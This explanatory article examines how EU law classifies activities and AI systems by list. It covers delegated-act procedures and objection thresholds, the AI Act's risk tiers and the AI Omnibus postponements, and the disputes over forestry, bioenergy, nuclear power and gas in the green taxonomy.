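# How Contested Classification Lists Shape AI Risk Tiers in European Union Law

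## How EU law writes and rewrites its lists

European Union law often regulates by list. A gas plant, a recruitment program or a large language model carries a legal consequence because an annex names it, it fits a definition, or a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The EU taxonomy ("the green list") classifies certain economic activities as environmentally sustainable. The AI Act sorts artificial intelligence into risk tiers and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. Governments, companies and campaigners have fought over the contents of both, and the outcome has depended partly on who may change an entry and how many votes it takes to stop the change.

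The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and puts them into effect. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, adopt them. Many of the disputes are about what the Commission may decide without a new vote by Parliament and the Council.

### Laws, delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines

Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text of a legislative act. If the act is a regulation, it then applies directly in every member state. The Taxonomy Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, are both regulations. So is the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act two years later. According to the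 Official Journal, the Union's gazette, Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the act was signed on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, instead dates the adoption to 29 May.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) lets legislators give the Commission a limited power to make general rules by delegated act. A delegated act can supplement a law by adding detail in a separate text, or it can amend non-essential parts of the law itself.

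The two regimes use this power differently. In the Taxonomy Regulation, Parliament and Council wrote definitions but no list of green activities, and told the Commission to supplement the definitions with technical screening criteria, the detailed and often numerical conditions that an activity must meet. In the AI Act, Parliament and Council wrote the first lists as annexes and gave the Commission power to amend some of them. The Commission's powers under Article 97 cover Annex III (the list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring), the exemption from that list, and the computing threshold for the most capable models. They do not cover Annex I, the list of EU product laws through which AI in regulated products can become high-risk. Changing Annex I takes a new law, so the Union needed the AI Omnibus to move machinery from one part of it to another.

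The treaty also reserves the "essential elements" of an area for the legislative act, so no delegated act may settle them. That act must spell out the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates. Article 290 does not define "essential", but the term refers to the political choices that only Parliament and Council may make. The Court of Justice clarified the limit in a case about surveillance of the Union's external borders. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013) analyse the case in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*. Chamon (2021) adds in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* that the treaty requires a delegation to be specific as well as limited to non-essential elements.

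The Taxonomy Regulation is an example of where legislators draw this line. They set six environmental objectives and excluded electricity from solid fossil fuels in the Regulation itself, so the Commission could not admit coal power even if its experts recommended it. They also defined a transitional activity as one that has no feasible low-carbon alternative but still supports the move to climate neutrality. They did not specify which activities qualify or at what emission levels. Austria later asked the EU courts whether the Commission had exceeded its powers when it decided these points.

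Implementing acts, which rest on Article 291 of the treaty, have a narrower purpose. They set uniform conditions for carrying out an existing law and cannot amend it. Under the usual "examination procedure", a committee of member-state officials votes on the Commission's draft, and Parliament has no veto. The AI Act uses implementing acts to set rules for running regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies test new systems.

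The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets a law, but they are not binding, and a court can interpret the law differently. They can still matter a lot in practice, because a company deciding whether its product is high-risk will consult them first. The AI Omnibus also requires member states to take them into account when setting penalties. The choice between a binding act and guidance is political. The original AI Act empowered the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting a template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The AI Omnibus removed that power and instead provided for guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, with the stated aim of giving providers flexibility.

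### How a delegated act comes into being

The process starts with the empowerment, the clause in the law that gives the Commission its task. The Taxonomy Regulation required the Commission to adopt criteria for climate change mitigation by 31 December 2020. The criteria had to be quantitative, with thresholds "to the extent possible", and based on "conclusive scientific evidence" and the precautionary principle. The same article requires the Commission to weigh the effect on markets, including the risk that some assets lose their value. Experts who find a criterion too weak and industries that find it too strict can therefore both cite a clause in the law.

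The Commission then consults experts. For the green list, it must ask the Platform on Sustainable Finance, whose members come from EU agencies, business, civil society and universities. A second group, of national officials, advises on whether the Platform's approach is appropriate. The Commission chairs the Platform and publishes its minutes. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to follow the advice.

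The AI Omnibus describes the consultation duty for its own delegated acts more loosely, as "appropriate consultations" that include experts. It also adds a safeguard from a 2016 agreement between the three institutions. Parliament and Council receive all documents at the same time as the national experts and may send their own experts to the meetings. Members who dislike a draft can therefore object while the Commission can still change it.

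The Commission also seeks advice when it revises acts already in force. On 4 March 2026 it asked the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's financial regulators, for advice on its review of the taxonomy's disclosure rules. One of them, the securities authority ESMA (2026), consulted the public from 1 July to 12 August and delivered its final report on 29 October.

A draft comes next, and the public can usually comment on it. The European Commission, for example, took feedback on amendments to its taxonomy criteria for four weeks from 17 March 2026. Adoption follows, and for the taxonomy it can take two stages. The law firm Linklaters describes in *European Commission publishes Taxonomy Delegated Acts* how the Commission approved two acts "in principle" and postponed formal adoption until translations into all the official languages were ready. The delay matters because the period for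 objections starts only when the Commission formally notifies Parliament and Council.

During the objection period, either institution can stop the act but cannot amend it. If the period ends without an objection, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal and it enters into force. This can happen sooner if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object.

The first set of climate criteria shows the whole sequence. The Commission adopted them on 4 June 2021, five months after the legal deadline. A Council of the EU document gives 7 June as the notification date and 8 October as the initial deadline for objections, and addresses a request to extend that deadline by two months. The act appeared in the Official Journal on 9 December and applied from 1 January 2022. Later taxonomy acts moved somewhat faster. The one on nuclear power and gas took about four months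 from adoption to publication, and the one on the remaining environmental objectives took just under five.

On 26 November 2026 the Commission revised the criteria again, adopting simplified versions that it said it would send to Parliament and Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026). If the Commission notified them immediately, they have until late March 2027 to object, or until late May if either asks for more time.

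### Objections, and why silence lets an act pass

Each law sets its own periods. The table adds the Machinery Regulation to the two main regimes because, under the AI Omnibus, the Commission will use that law to write requirements for high-risk AI in machines.

| Law | Time to object | Possible extension | Longest total | Duration of the Commission's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy Regulation, Article 23 | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | Indefinite |
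| AI Act, Article 97 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 5 years, renewed unless Parliament or Council opposes |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 47 | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 5 years, renewed unless Parliament or Council opposes |

An extension needs only the initiative of one institution, but an objection is harder to pass. Under Article 290, Parliament must object by a majority of its component members, which means a majority of all seats rather than of votes cast. When Parliament voted on the nuclear and gas act in 2022, EU Law Live, a legal news service, put the threshold at 353 votes. Parliament has since grown to 720 seats, so the threshold is now 361. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect on the result as voting for the Commission's act.

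The Council can object only by qualified majority. Because it acts here without a Commission proposal, the treaty requires the stricter form of that majority, which is 72 per cent of member states (20 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Eight governments can therefore prevent an objection by doing nothing, even if the other 19 support it.

A delegated act becomes law unless Parliament or the Council musters a majority against it, whereas an ordinary bill needs the approval of both. This arrangement is sensible, because the two institutions delegate to avoid debating each technical detail again. But it allows an act to become law even when most of the members present oppose it, if they hold less than half of all seats. The absence of an objection is also poor evidence that either institution agreed with the contents. Some members may have backed the act, while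 others may have thought it a minor matter or preferred a flawed text to none.

Timing also makes a delegated act harder to block. In Orgalim's *Joint industry statement on the Delegated Act* (2025), business groups urged members of Parliament not to object to a set of taxonomy amendments due to apply about a month later. They argued that companies had already begun to adapt their reporting systems and that an objection "at this late stage" would create legal uncertainty. Supporters of almost any delegated act could make this argument towards the end of the objection period, whatever the act's merits.

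Either Parliament or the Council may also revoke the delegation altogether, at any time and by the same majorities. Revocation stops future changes to a list but leaves acts already in force unaffected.

### What the green label does

An activity qualifies for the taxonomy label if it meets four conditions in Article 3 of the Taxonomy Regulation. It must contribute substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, do no significant harm to the others, respect minimum safeguards on labour and human rights, and meet the technical screening criteria. Large companies must report the share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure associated with qualifying activities. Funds with an environmental objective must tell investors what proportion of their holdings is in such activities, and other funds must state that their investments do not take the EU criteria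 into account.

Companies do not have to meet the label's criteria, and investors may put their money where they like, as Linklaters points out. The label matters because it affects the supply of capital. The Commission counts €1.2 trillion of capital investment in qualifying activities since 2021, The Brussels Times reports, though that total does not show how much would have been invested anyway. Fewer companies now have to report. The Omnibus I Directive on sustainability reporting (a different law from the AI Omnibus) entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). It limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover. The same limits apply to companies under the Taxonomy Regulation, according to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive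 simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*.

### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk AI systems are lawful, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation and quality management, and must have the system's conformity assessed before it goes on the market. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system enters the high-risk tier through Annex I or Annex III.

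A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The chapter classifies these models by capability and places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk".

These rules apply in stages. Eight of the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, on 2 December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Omnibus postponed the dates for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and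 August 2025 and published a first standard for high-risk AI only in October 2026.

The dates also determine which systems are exempt. A high-risk system whose first unit reached the market before the relevant date need not comply until its design changes significantly, and the same applies to further units of that model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Each postponement therefore exempts more systems, even if neither annex changes.

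### Three ways to draw a boundary

The simplest boundary is a named entry. Annex III lists recruitment, and Annex I lists the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Anyone can look up an entry, and disputes about one are usually about whether it belongs on the list. But lists become outdated, because drafters can include only what they thought of, and someone must amend the list when a new use appears.

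Other boundaries depend on purpose or effect. Under the AI Act, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, so its own description of the product carries great weight under the first test. The second test limits this freedom, because software sold purely as a convenience still counts if a malfunction could hurt someone. The taxonomy's tests for "significant harm" and for the absence of a feasible low-carbon alternative are of the same type. Such tests can cover cases that no drafter foresaw, but they create uncertainty because two competent assessors may disagree.

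A numerical threshold removes most of that doubt, because a power plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour are either below the limit or not. The AI Act sets a similar threshold for general-purpose models, based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train them. But a number is usually a proxy for something harder to measure, such as climate damage or dangerous capability, and it can become less accurate as technology changes. Nearly identical cases can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A small edit to the text can also have a large effect. With the limits for sustainability reporting at 1,000 employees and €450 million, a company with 900 employees has no duty to report, regardless of its emissions.

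Actual classifications combine these devices. AI inside a lift is high-risk only if Annex I names the law on lifts, the AI is a safety component (or is itself the product), and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A firm that wants a different result can try to change whichever of these parts is easiest to change. Changing a definition can remove as many products from the tier as striking a name from an annex, and can draw far less attention.

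### Who wants to be on which list

Firms usually want to be on the green list and off the high-risk list. The recitals of the Taxonomy Regulation, which give the reasons for the law, state that common criteria should make it easier for businesses to raise money across borders for sustainable activities. Under the regulation, investors who think an activity deserves the label can inform the Platform, which helps the Commission analyse requests for new or revised criteria.

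High-risk status brings costs before any comparable reward. The recitals of the AI Omnibus cite a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a definition that risked extending high-risk status further than the actual risk justified. They show what persuaded the legislators, but they do not quantify the burden or the harm that the requirements might prevent.

The pattern has exceptions. A company that doesn't need green investors gains little from the label. A wind-farm operator may want gas kept off the green list because the two compete for the same money. The Taxonomy Regulation also treats distorted competition between activities as something to avoid. A company whose AI already meets the high-risk requirements may not mind if its rivals have to meet them too.

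The difference in incentives also affects what regulators learn. A firm seeking the green label has reason to produce data showing that it meets the criteria, and the regulator must check whether those data make the firm look better than it is. Firms that want to stay out of the high-risk tier have reason to describe their systems as modest, auxiliary or unrelated to safety, and they hold much of the evidence about how those systems behave.

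The objection procedure works the same way in both regimes, but it helps different parties. When the Commission adds an activity to the green list, the industry concerned needs only to prevent a majority from objecting. If the Commission were to add a use to Annex III by delegated act, the industry concerned would have to assemble a majority of 361 members of Parliament or 20 governments to block it. Companies that fear high-risk status therefore have good reason to make their case while the Commission is still drafting, or to seek a change in the law itself.

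## Forestry and bioenergy in the first green list, 2018–2021

The first climate delegated act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2021), takes up 349 pages of the Official Journal and sets criteria for activities from steelmaking to wetland restoration. Members of the Commission's own advisory group first walked out over forestry and bioenergy, which is energy from wood, crops and organic waste. Nuclear power and gas later dominated the public argument about the green list.

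### The two expert groups

The Commission proposed the Taxonomy Regulation in May 2018, and its Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance started work that July, before Parliament and Council had agreed on the proposal. The group's 35 members came from civil society, universities, business and finance, and officials from EU and international bodies took part as additional members and observers. The group also worked on green bonds, climate benchmarks and corporate reporting. The European Commission (2020) counts ten reports and five calls for feedback in two years. The final taxonomy report came out on 9 March 2020, three months before the legislators signed the Regulation, and the group's mandate ended that September.

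The Platform on Sustainable Finance succeeded it as a permanent group under Article 20 of the Regulation. The Platform inherited a finished proposal for the climate criteria, so its members' task was to advise on how the Commission used that proposal and to develop criteria for further activities.

Governments took part through a separate body, the Member States Expert Group, which had one or two officials from each country and met every two or three months. The lead authors from the Technical Expert Group often came to present their work and take questions. Fifteen governments sent detailed comments on the final report in spring 2020, more than a year before the formal period for objections began.

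### Turning two legal phrases into tests

Two of the Regulation's conditions for the label, "substantial contribution" and "do no significant harm", do not specify what a forest owner should measure. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares seven ways of writing a criterion, such as a performance target, a required practice or a required planning process, and checks each for consistency with EU policy, environmental integrity, fairness between competitors and ease of use. A numerical threshold works well for electricity, where it is set at 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the plant's life cycle. Commission staff found no defensible threshold for forests, because the carbon a hectare can absorb depends on its soil, climate and species.

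For the second phrase, Commission staff checked whether each activity risked significant harm to each of the other objectives, and wrote a criterion only where it did. Most of these criteria mirror existing EU law, so that the same conditions apply to activities outside the Union. In about a tenth of cases, EU law did not prevent the harm, so the staff added a new criterion.

The experts' forestry criteria are in the Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance's *Updated methodology & Updated Technical Screening Criteria* (2020). An owner of an existing forest had to meet three conditions together:

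- follow sustainable practices, which included regenerating the forest after harvest and not converting land that had been rich in carbon in or after January 2008;
- establish a verified baseline of the forest's greenhouse gas balance, calculated from the area, the species and their growth rates;
- show, in a plan that an outside certifier or public authority reviewed every ten years, that carbon stocks stayed level or rose over the rotation period, the time from planting to harvest.

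The EU already had a standard for bioenergy in the Renewable Energy Directive, which determines which fuels count towards the EU's renewable energy targets. For wood, the directive accepts evidence that the country of origin has suitable forestry laws or, failing that, that the sourcing area has suitable management systems. The experts pointed out that this is a check on risk, and that the directive does not require a substantial contribution to cutting emissions. They therefore recommended requiring larger emission savings than the directive did and narrowing the permitted fuels to the "advanced" feedstocks in Part A of its Annex IX, which excluded used cooking oil and certain animal fats.

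Environmental groups did not consider this standard strict. On the day the report came out, WWF's *Experts* (2020) called it too lax on forestry and objected that it still allowed some bioenergy with higher emissions than fossil fuels. The Commission's staff later listed whole trees among the Part A feedstocks that a stricter rule could exclude, which partly supports the objection.

### What the Commission changed

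| Point | Expert group, March 2020 | Delegated act, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest carbon | Stocks level or rising against a measured baseline over the rotation period | Net emissions over 30 years lower than under business as usual |
| Small holdings | Same criteria, with reporting through regional schemes allowed | No climate benefit analysis below 13 hectares |
| Bioenergy | Only "advanced" feedstocks, with larger emission savings than the directive required | Mainly compliance with the Renewable Energy Directive |

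The first change made the carbon test stricter for some owners and looser for others. If an owner's usual management would keep the carbon stock level and the owner changes nothing, the forest passes the experts' test but fails the Commission's, because it does no better than business as usual. If usual management would reduce the stock by a tenth and the owner halves the loss, the forest fails the experts' test but passes the Commission's. As a safeguard, the text reproduced in Exportkreditgarantien's *Forest management* limits this comparison with business as usual to forests in sourcing areas that maintain or strengthen their carbon stocks over the long term, so one holding can lose carbon but the wider area should not.

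The exemption for small holdings appeared only after the public had commented on the November 2020 draft. By then the Technical Expert Group's mandate had ended. Robin Wood's *Request for internal review* (2022), a legal challenge by several environmental groups, alleges that the Commission consulted neither expert group about it. The impact assessment's detailed analysis covers the November draft and leaves out the later changes. It also gives the size limit as 25 hectares instead of 13.

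It is hard to tell how much forest the exemption covers. The experts put the average private holding at about 13 hectares and reported that two thirds of private holdings are smaller than three, so the exemption frees most private owners from the analysis. On those figures, holdings under three hectares make up at most about 15 per cent of the private forest area. The experts did not give the share in holdings of between three and 13 hectares, which is needed to work out the total area exempted.

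The Commission's staff acknowledged that keeping the experts' list of bioenergy feedstocks would favour environmental ambition, while a broader list would favour consistency with existing law and ease of use, "at the possible expense of a higher level of environmental ambition". The Commission chose consistency. In *NGO coalition sues European Commission over inclusion of bioenergy in EU taxonomy*, Genicot describes compliance with the directive as the main criterion for both bioenergy and forestry.

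The Commission also removed the "transitional" label that the November draft had attached to bioenergy. The Regulation requires a review of the criteria for transitional activities at least every three years, so the change removed bioenergy from that requirement.

### Who wanted the changes

In their comments on the experts' report, several governments had asked for looser forestry rules. According to the European Commission's summary, they argued that the EU treaty provides for no common forestry policy, so the act should not shift powers from member states to the Union. They added that private owners hold much of Europe's forest and that new reporting schemes would burden these owners. Some also objected that "close-to-nature" forestry, which the experts had included in their tests for significant harm, was a new and unestablished concept. On bioenergy, every government that commented explicitly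 on the experts' departure from the Renewable Energy Directive criticised it.

BirdLife's *EU legislation to prevent greenwashing becomes ultimate greenwashing tool* (2021) names these governments, which the Commission's summary does not. It accuses the Commission of "caving in" to the forest industry and its "political sponsors" in the Finnish and Swedish governments. This is an opponent's account, but one figure from the consultation fits it. Excluding the largest campaign, 17.8 per cent of responses to the November draft came from Sweden, almost as many as from France, which has more than six times Sweden's population.

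The governments were right that the treaty leaves forest policy to member states, and the Technical Expert Group had acknowledged that responsibility. But no forest owner has to seek the green label. The governments' stronger point was that if lenders came to expect the label, owners might have to follow the EU's criteria to borrow on good terms.

At the time, only large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to report under the taxonomy. A family with ten hectares of forest needed the criteria only if it wanted to attract green investors. Any burden on small owners would have come indirectly, through banks or timber buyers.

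Industry made similar requests in the consultation of November and December 2020. Forest owners, companies and associations sent about 100 near-identical submissions opposing the requirement to improve on business as usual and complaining of paperwork. About 40 submissions, mainly from companies, asked for less strict bioenergy criteria and the removal of the transitional label. A campaign for stricter rules produced 44,774 of the 46,591 responses. The final text moved towards the positions of the two small campaigns on several points, but they may not have caused the changes, because governments had already made many of the same arguments in the spring.

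The forest owners did not get all they wanted either. In December 2021 their European federation, CEPF (2021), was still warning that the 30-year analysis and regular outside checks would add paperwork and could reduce profits.

### The walkout of April 2021

The dispute became public when a draft of the final act leaked. On 31 March 2021 five organisations and four individual experts on the Platform wrote to the Commission threatening to reconsider their participation, as Agence Europe's *Nine NGOs and experts threaten to leave Platform on Sustainable Finance* reports. They objected to the criteria for forestry, bioenergy and fossil gas.

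The act the Commission presented on 21 April dropped the gas criteria but kept those for forestry and bioenergy. The same five organisations suspended their work that day: WWF, BirdLife, Transport & Environment, the consumer association BEUC and ECOS, which campaigns on environmental standards. In Transport & Environment's *Greenwashing EU finance law sparks walk out*, they demanded talks with the Commission on protecting the law's scientific basis. BirdLife's head of policy, Ariel Brunner, objected to the use of independent experts as a "smoke screen" for political decisions.

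The suspension lasted less than six weeks. Kohan (2021), in *BirdLife resumes activities in EU Commission's Platform on Sustainable Finance*, announced BirdLife's return on 31 May. BEUC (2021) followed a day later, still maintaining that the Commission had disregarded the Platform's advice under pressure from member states and business. The Commission formally adopted the act on 4 June. On 9 June more than 90 organisations asked all 705 members of Parliament to suspend their scrutiny until the Commission had published its plans for the Renewable Energy Directive and a new forest strategy (Kohan, 2021, *BirdLife and 90+ NGOs call on MEPs to halt approval*). Parliament let the act pass. The five organisations left the Platform for good in September 2022. BirdLife (2022), in *NGOs walk out of expert Taxonomy group over lack of independence*, added nuclear power and gas to the subjects on which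 it said the Commission had ignored expert advice.

The Commission defended its criteria by pointing to the Regulation, which requires them to be easy to use and fit with existing EU policy as well as scientifically sound. Its staff argued that Europe had no agreed and verifiable definition of sustainable forest management, so a management plan with a climate analysis was clearer than the experts' list of practices. On bioenergy, they warned of market disruption if "swaths of business" that counted as sustainable under one EU law lost that status under another. They also expected a shorter feedstock list to require a new certification scheme, at a cost to individual forest owners.

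The argument from consistency is weaker than the one from usability. According to the same impact assessment, criteria for a substantial contribution should usually go beyond EU law, because rewarding mere compliance would label whole sectors green without any improvement. For new buildings, the Commission asked for energy performance at least 20 per cent better than the legal standard. It chose differently for bioenergy, and fear of upsetting an established market explains this better than science does.

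### Why farming stayed off the list

The experts had also proposed criteria for livestock and for two groups of crops, and the November draft included all three. More than 550 respondents commented on agriculture, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Many wanted the criteria to align more closely with the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm subsidies, while environmental groups wanted livestock removed.

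The Commission withdrew the whole farming sector from the list. Parliament, Council and Commission were still negotiating a reform of EU farm policy, and the Commission said it did not want to prejudge the result. It planned to include the sector in a later act.

Forestry was in much the same position as farming. The Commission was preparing a new forest strategy, and the Renewable Energy Directive was due for revision. The Commission had treated unfinished legislation as a reason to wait on farming, but it kept forestry and bioenergy on the list and promised to review the criteria once the new rules were ready. This gave the industry its green label in the meantime.

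### Court rulings and simplification

Environmental groups can ask an EU institution to review one of its acts and can sue if it refuses. Robin Wood and six other organisations requested a review in February 2022, and the Commission rejected it in July. The General Court (2026) dismissed their case on 18 March 2026.

The judges held that the Commission has broad discretion in such complex assessments, so the groups had to show that its reasoning was implausible. The groups failed to show this for the comparison with business as usual. The court read the Regulation to mean that "strengthening" carbon sinks includes preventing their decline, and that the criteria must be numerical only "to the extent possible". The groups had proposed a fixed minimum for carbon uptake. The Commission replied that such a minimum could exclude old-growth and boreal forests, and the groups did not contest this.

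They also argued that a threshold of 13 hectares, the average size of a holding, was too high to count as negligible, and that owners might split large forests to avoid the analysis. The court saw nothing irrational in using the average and left it to member states to prevent abuse. It also noted that exempt owners still need a forest management plan.

In September 2025 the same court had rejected a related challenge to the rules on bioenergy, basic chemicals and plastics, brought by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. According to Proskauer's *General Court upholds European Commission's approach to nuclear and gas*, that judgment confirmed the Commission's wide discretion over the criteria. Neither ruling establishes that the Commission chose the best criteria for the climate. In the Robin Wood case the judges remarked that the groups had submitted no study showing how to quantify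 the emission cuts they wanted from forestry.

Meanwhile, the Commission was simplifying the taxonomy. Amendments adopted in July 2025 let companies skip assessing activities that make up less than 10 per cent of turnover, capital expenditure or operating expenditure. Because the Omnibus I Directive raised the size limits for reporting, few forest owners are legally required to apply the criteria.

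The Commission published draft changes to the criteria on 17 March 2026, a day before the Robin Wood judgment, with the stated aim of "enhancing the usability" of the 2021 act. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) begins by replacing the section on afforestation, the planting of new forests. The Brussels Times reported in November that the Commission had adopted simplified criteria, but the existing ones apply until the new ones take effect.

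## Nuclear power and fossil gas in the green list, 2019–2022

The Commission left nuclear power and fossil gas out of the first climate act and promised to deal with them in a second. It did so in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1214* (2022), known as the Complementary Climate Delegated Act. The act admits both to the green list under conditions and has applied since 1 January 2023.

### What Parliament and Council left open

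Parliament and governments argued about nuclear power throughout the negotiations on the Taxonomy Regulation and left the question to the Commission, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Technical assessment of nuclear energy* (2021). The Regulation keeps coal power off the list but does not exclude gas or nuclear power. It refers to nuclear power only indirectly, for example in a clause that treats an activity as significantly harmful if the long-term disposal of its waste may cause significant and long-term harm to the environment.

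The Commission also had to find a legal category for nuclear energy, which is not renewable and, in the Commission's view, fitted none of the other low-carbon categories in Article 10(1). The remaining option was Article 10(2), which covers transitional activities. These activities must have no feasible low-carbon alternative, match the best emissions performance in their sector, and avoid hampering low-carbon alternatives or locking in carbon-intensive assets.

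The Commission classified gas the same way, but the category suits neither source well. A reactor's life-cycle emissions are comparable to those of renewables, so treating it as a stopgap until low-carbon power arrives is odd. Gas fits poorly because it competes with wind and solar farms that already exist. The Commission responded in the recitals that low-carbon alternatives may not yet be available "at a sufficient scale" to meet demand continuously and reliably.

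### An unanswered question about nuclear waste

In March 2020 the Technical Expert Group found clear evidence that nuclear power could help to limit climate change, but could not conclude that it did no significant harm to other environmental objectives. Nuclear Engineering International's *EU green investment rules ignore nuclear* reports that the group had received evidence of many engineered safeguards but still saw "empirical data gaps", for example on the long-term management of high-level waste. According to NucNet, the group considered temporary storage followed by deep burial the most promising approach, but no deep repository was operating anywhere in the world. The group left nuclear power out of its recommendations and asked for a study by specialists.

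Opponents could use this result to argue that, under the precautionary principle, doubt was reason enough to keep nuclear power off the list. Supporters could reply that the group had not found harm and had said the question needed other expertise.

The experts had recommended holding gas to the same limit as other sources of electricity, 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the life cycle. No plant burning only fossil gas meets that limit without capturing its carbon. During the consultation on the first act in late 2020, many respondents asked the Commission to recognise gas as a transition fuel and to allow for countries' different starting points. In April 2021 the Commission postponed the decision on gas, citing the need for further technical assessment.

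### The Joint Research Centre's report and its reviewers

The Commission asked the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, to assess the whole nuclear life cycle against the test of no significant harm and to examine the state and prospects of long-term waste disposal. The JRC completed its report in March 2021. SNETP's *JRC concludes nuclear does not cause significant harm* (2021), from a nuclear technology platform, quotes the main finding that there is "no science-based evidence that nuclear energy does more harm" to health or the environment than the electricity technologies already on the green list.

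The JRC also judged that, on present knowledge, deep geological repositories are an appropriate and safe way to isolate high-level waste. It acknowledged that nobody had long-term experience of operating one, as Foro Nuclear's *Expert report suggests nuclear qualifies as green taxonomy investment* notes. The JRC described severe accidents as extremely improbable but not impossible.

Two groups reviewed the report and finished within a day of each other, in late June 2021. One was the Article 31 Group of Experts, radiation protection specialists who advise the Commission under the Euratom Treaty, the EU's treaty on nuclear energy. The group adopted its *Opinion of the Group of Experts referred to in Article 31* (2021) by 28 votes to one, with three abstentions. It agreed with the JRC about deep repositories, but accepted that nobody can demonstrate by observation how a repository will perform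 over thousands of years, so a licensing authority has to be convinced by argument. The dissenting expert objected that the JRC had left out nuclear proliferation and rare but very damaging accidents. The Commission replied that these were outside the JRC's terms of reference.

The radiation experts added that any European plant that could obtain a licence would automatically meet the radiation requirements in the JRC's proposed criteria. If so, those requirements add nothing to existing law for European reactors. The same objection applies to the first act's bioenergy criteria.

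The other review, by the Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks, was more critical. SCHEER (2021) broadly agreed that suitable criteria could prevent harm from operating reactors, but objected to the JRC's method, which in many cases showed only that nuclear power did less harm than at least one technology already on the list, not that it did no significant harm. If a listed hydropower dam damaged a river, for instance, a reactor could pass this comparison by doing slightly less damage. The comparison still has some value, because the Regulation requires technological neutrality and it would be hard to justify excluding one technology for harm that a listed technology also causes.

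SCHEER also doubted that regulation alone would prevent harm from uranium mining, much of which takes place outside Europe. It noted that the JRC's findings on waste rested on models without external validation and carried a moderate to high level of uncertainty. But it limited its comments on waste, the subject that had prompted the exercise, because it had no experts on long-term storage and no time to recruit any. The radiation experts were therefore the only official reviewers who fully examined the waste findings. A full SCHEER opinion, with outside specialists and a literature review, would have taken six months, and the Commission wanted an answer in three. The Commission then took another six months to circulate a draft of the act.

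*Sustainability at risk* (2021), from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, also questioned the JRC's assumptions and its treatment of waste, accident risk, proliferation and nuclear power's role in Europe's electricity supply.

### The draft of 31 December 2021

The Commission sent its draft to the Platform on Sustainable Finance on New Year's Eve and asked for comments by 12 January. The Platform's chair, Nathan Fabian, said this was too little time to agree on a joint position, according to Agence Europe's *‘Platform on Sustainable Finance’ forced to change its response to Commission consultation*. The Commission later extended the deadline to 21 January.

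Under the draft, gas plants could qualify for the label by meeting the existing life-cycle emissions limit of 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. A plant with a construction permit by the end of 2030 could instead emit up to 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or an average of 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of capacity over 20 years, if it met further conditions.

The European Commission held no public consultation and published no impact assessment. In the explanatory memorandum to its draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2021), it justified this by saying that most of the gas activities had undergone both for the first act, that the JRC had examined nuclear power in detail, and that publishing a draft in advance would probably have influenced the markets. The first reason is weak because the 550-kilogram limit was new and no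 other activity in the first act had one like it. The concern about markets is hard to reconcile with the Commission's handling of the first act, whose draft criteria, including some for gas, it published for comment in November 2020.

### The Platform's reply

The EU Platform on Sustainable Finance concluded in its *Response to the Complementary Delegated Act* (2022) that the proposed activities were not in line with the Taxonomy Regulation. Most members also saw a serious risk that the act would undermine the whole classification. They recommended deleting the second route for gas and keeping new and existing reactors off the list.

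The Platform's main legal objection concerned the definition of a transitional activity. In its reading, such an activity must contribute substantially to climate goals in its own right, and being useful to an energy system in transition is not enough. The Platform also objected to the Commission's phrase about "sufficient scale", because it had applied a different test to every other activity. Some members disagreed. They read Article 10(2) as open to activities that help the transition by reducing their emissions, and they thought the gas criteria were a useful way to identify such activities.

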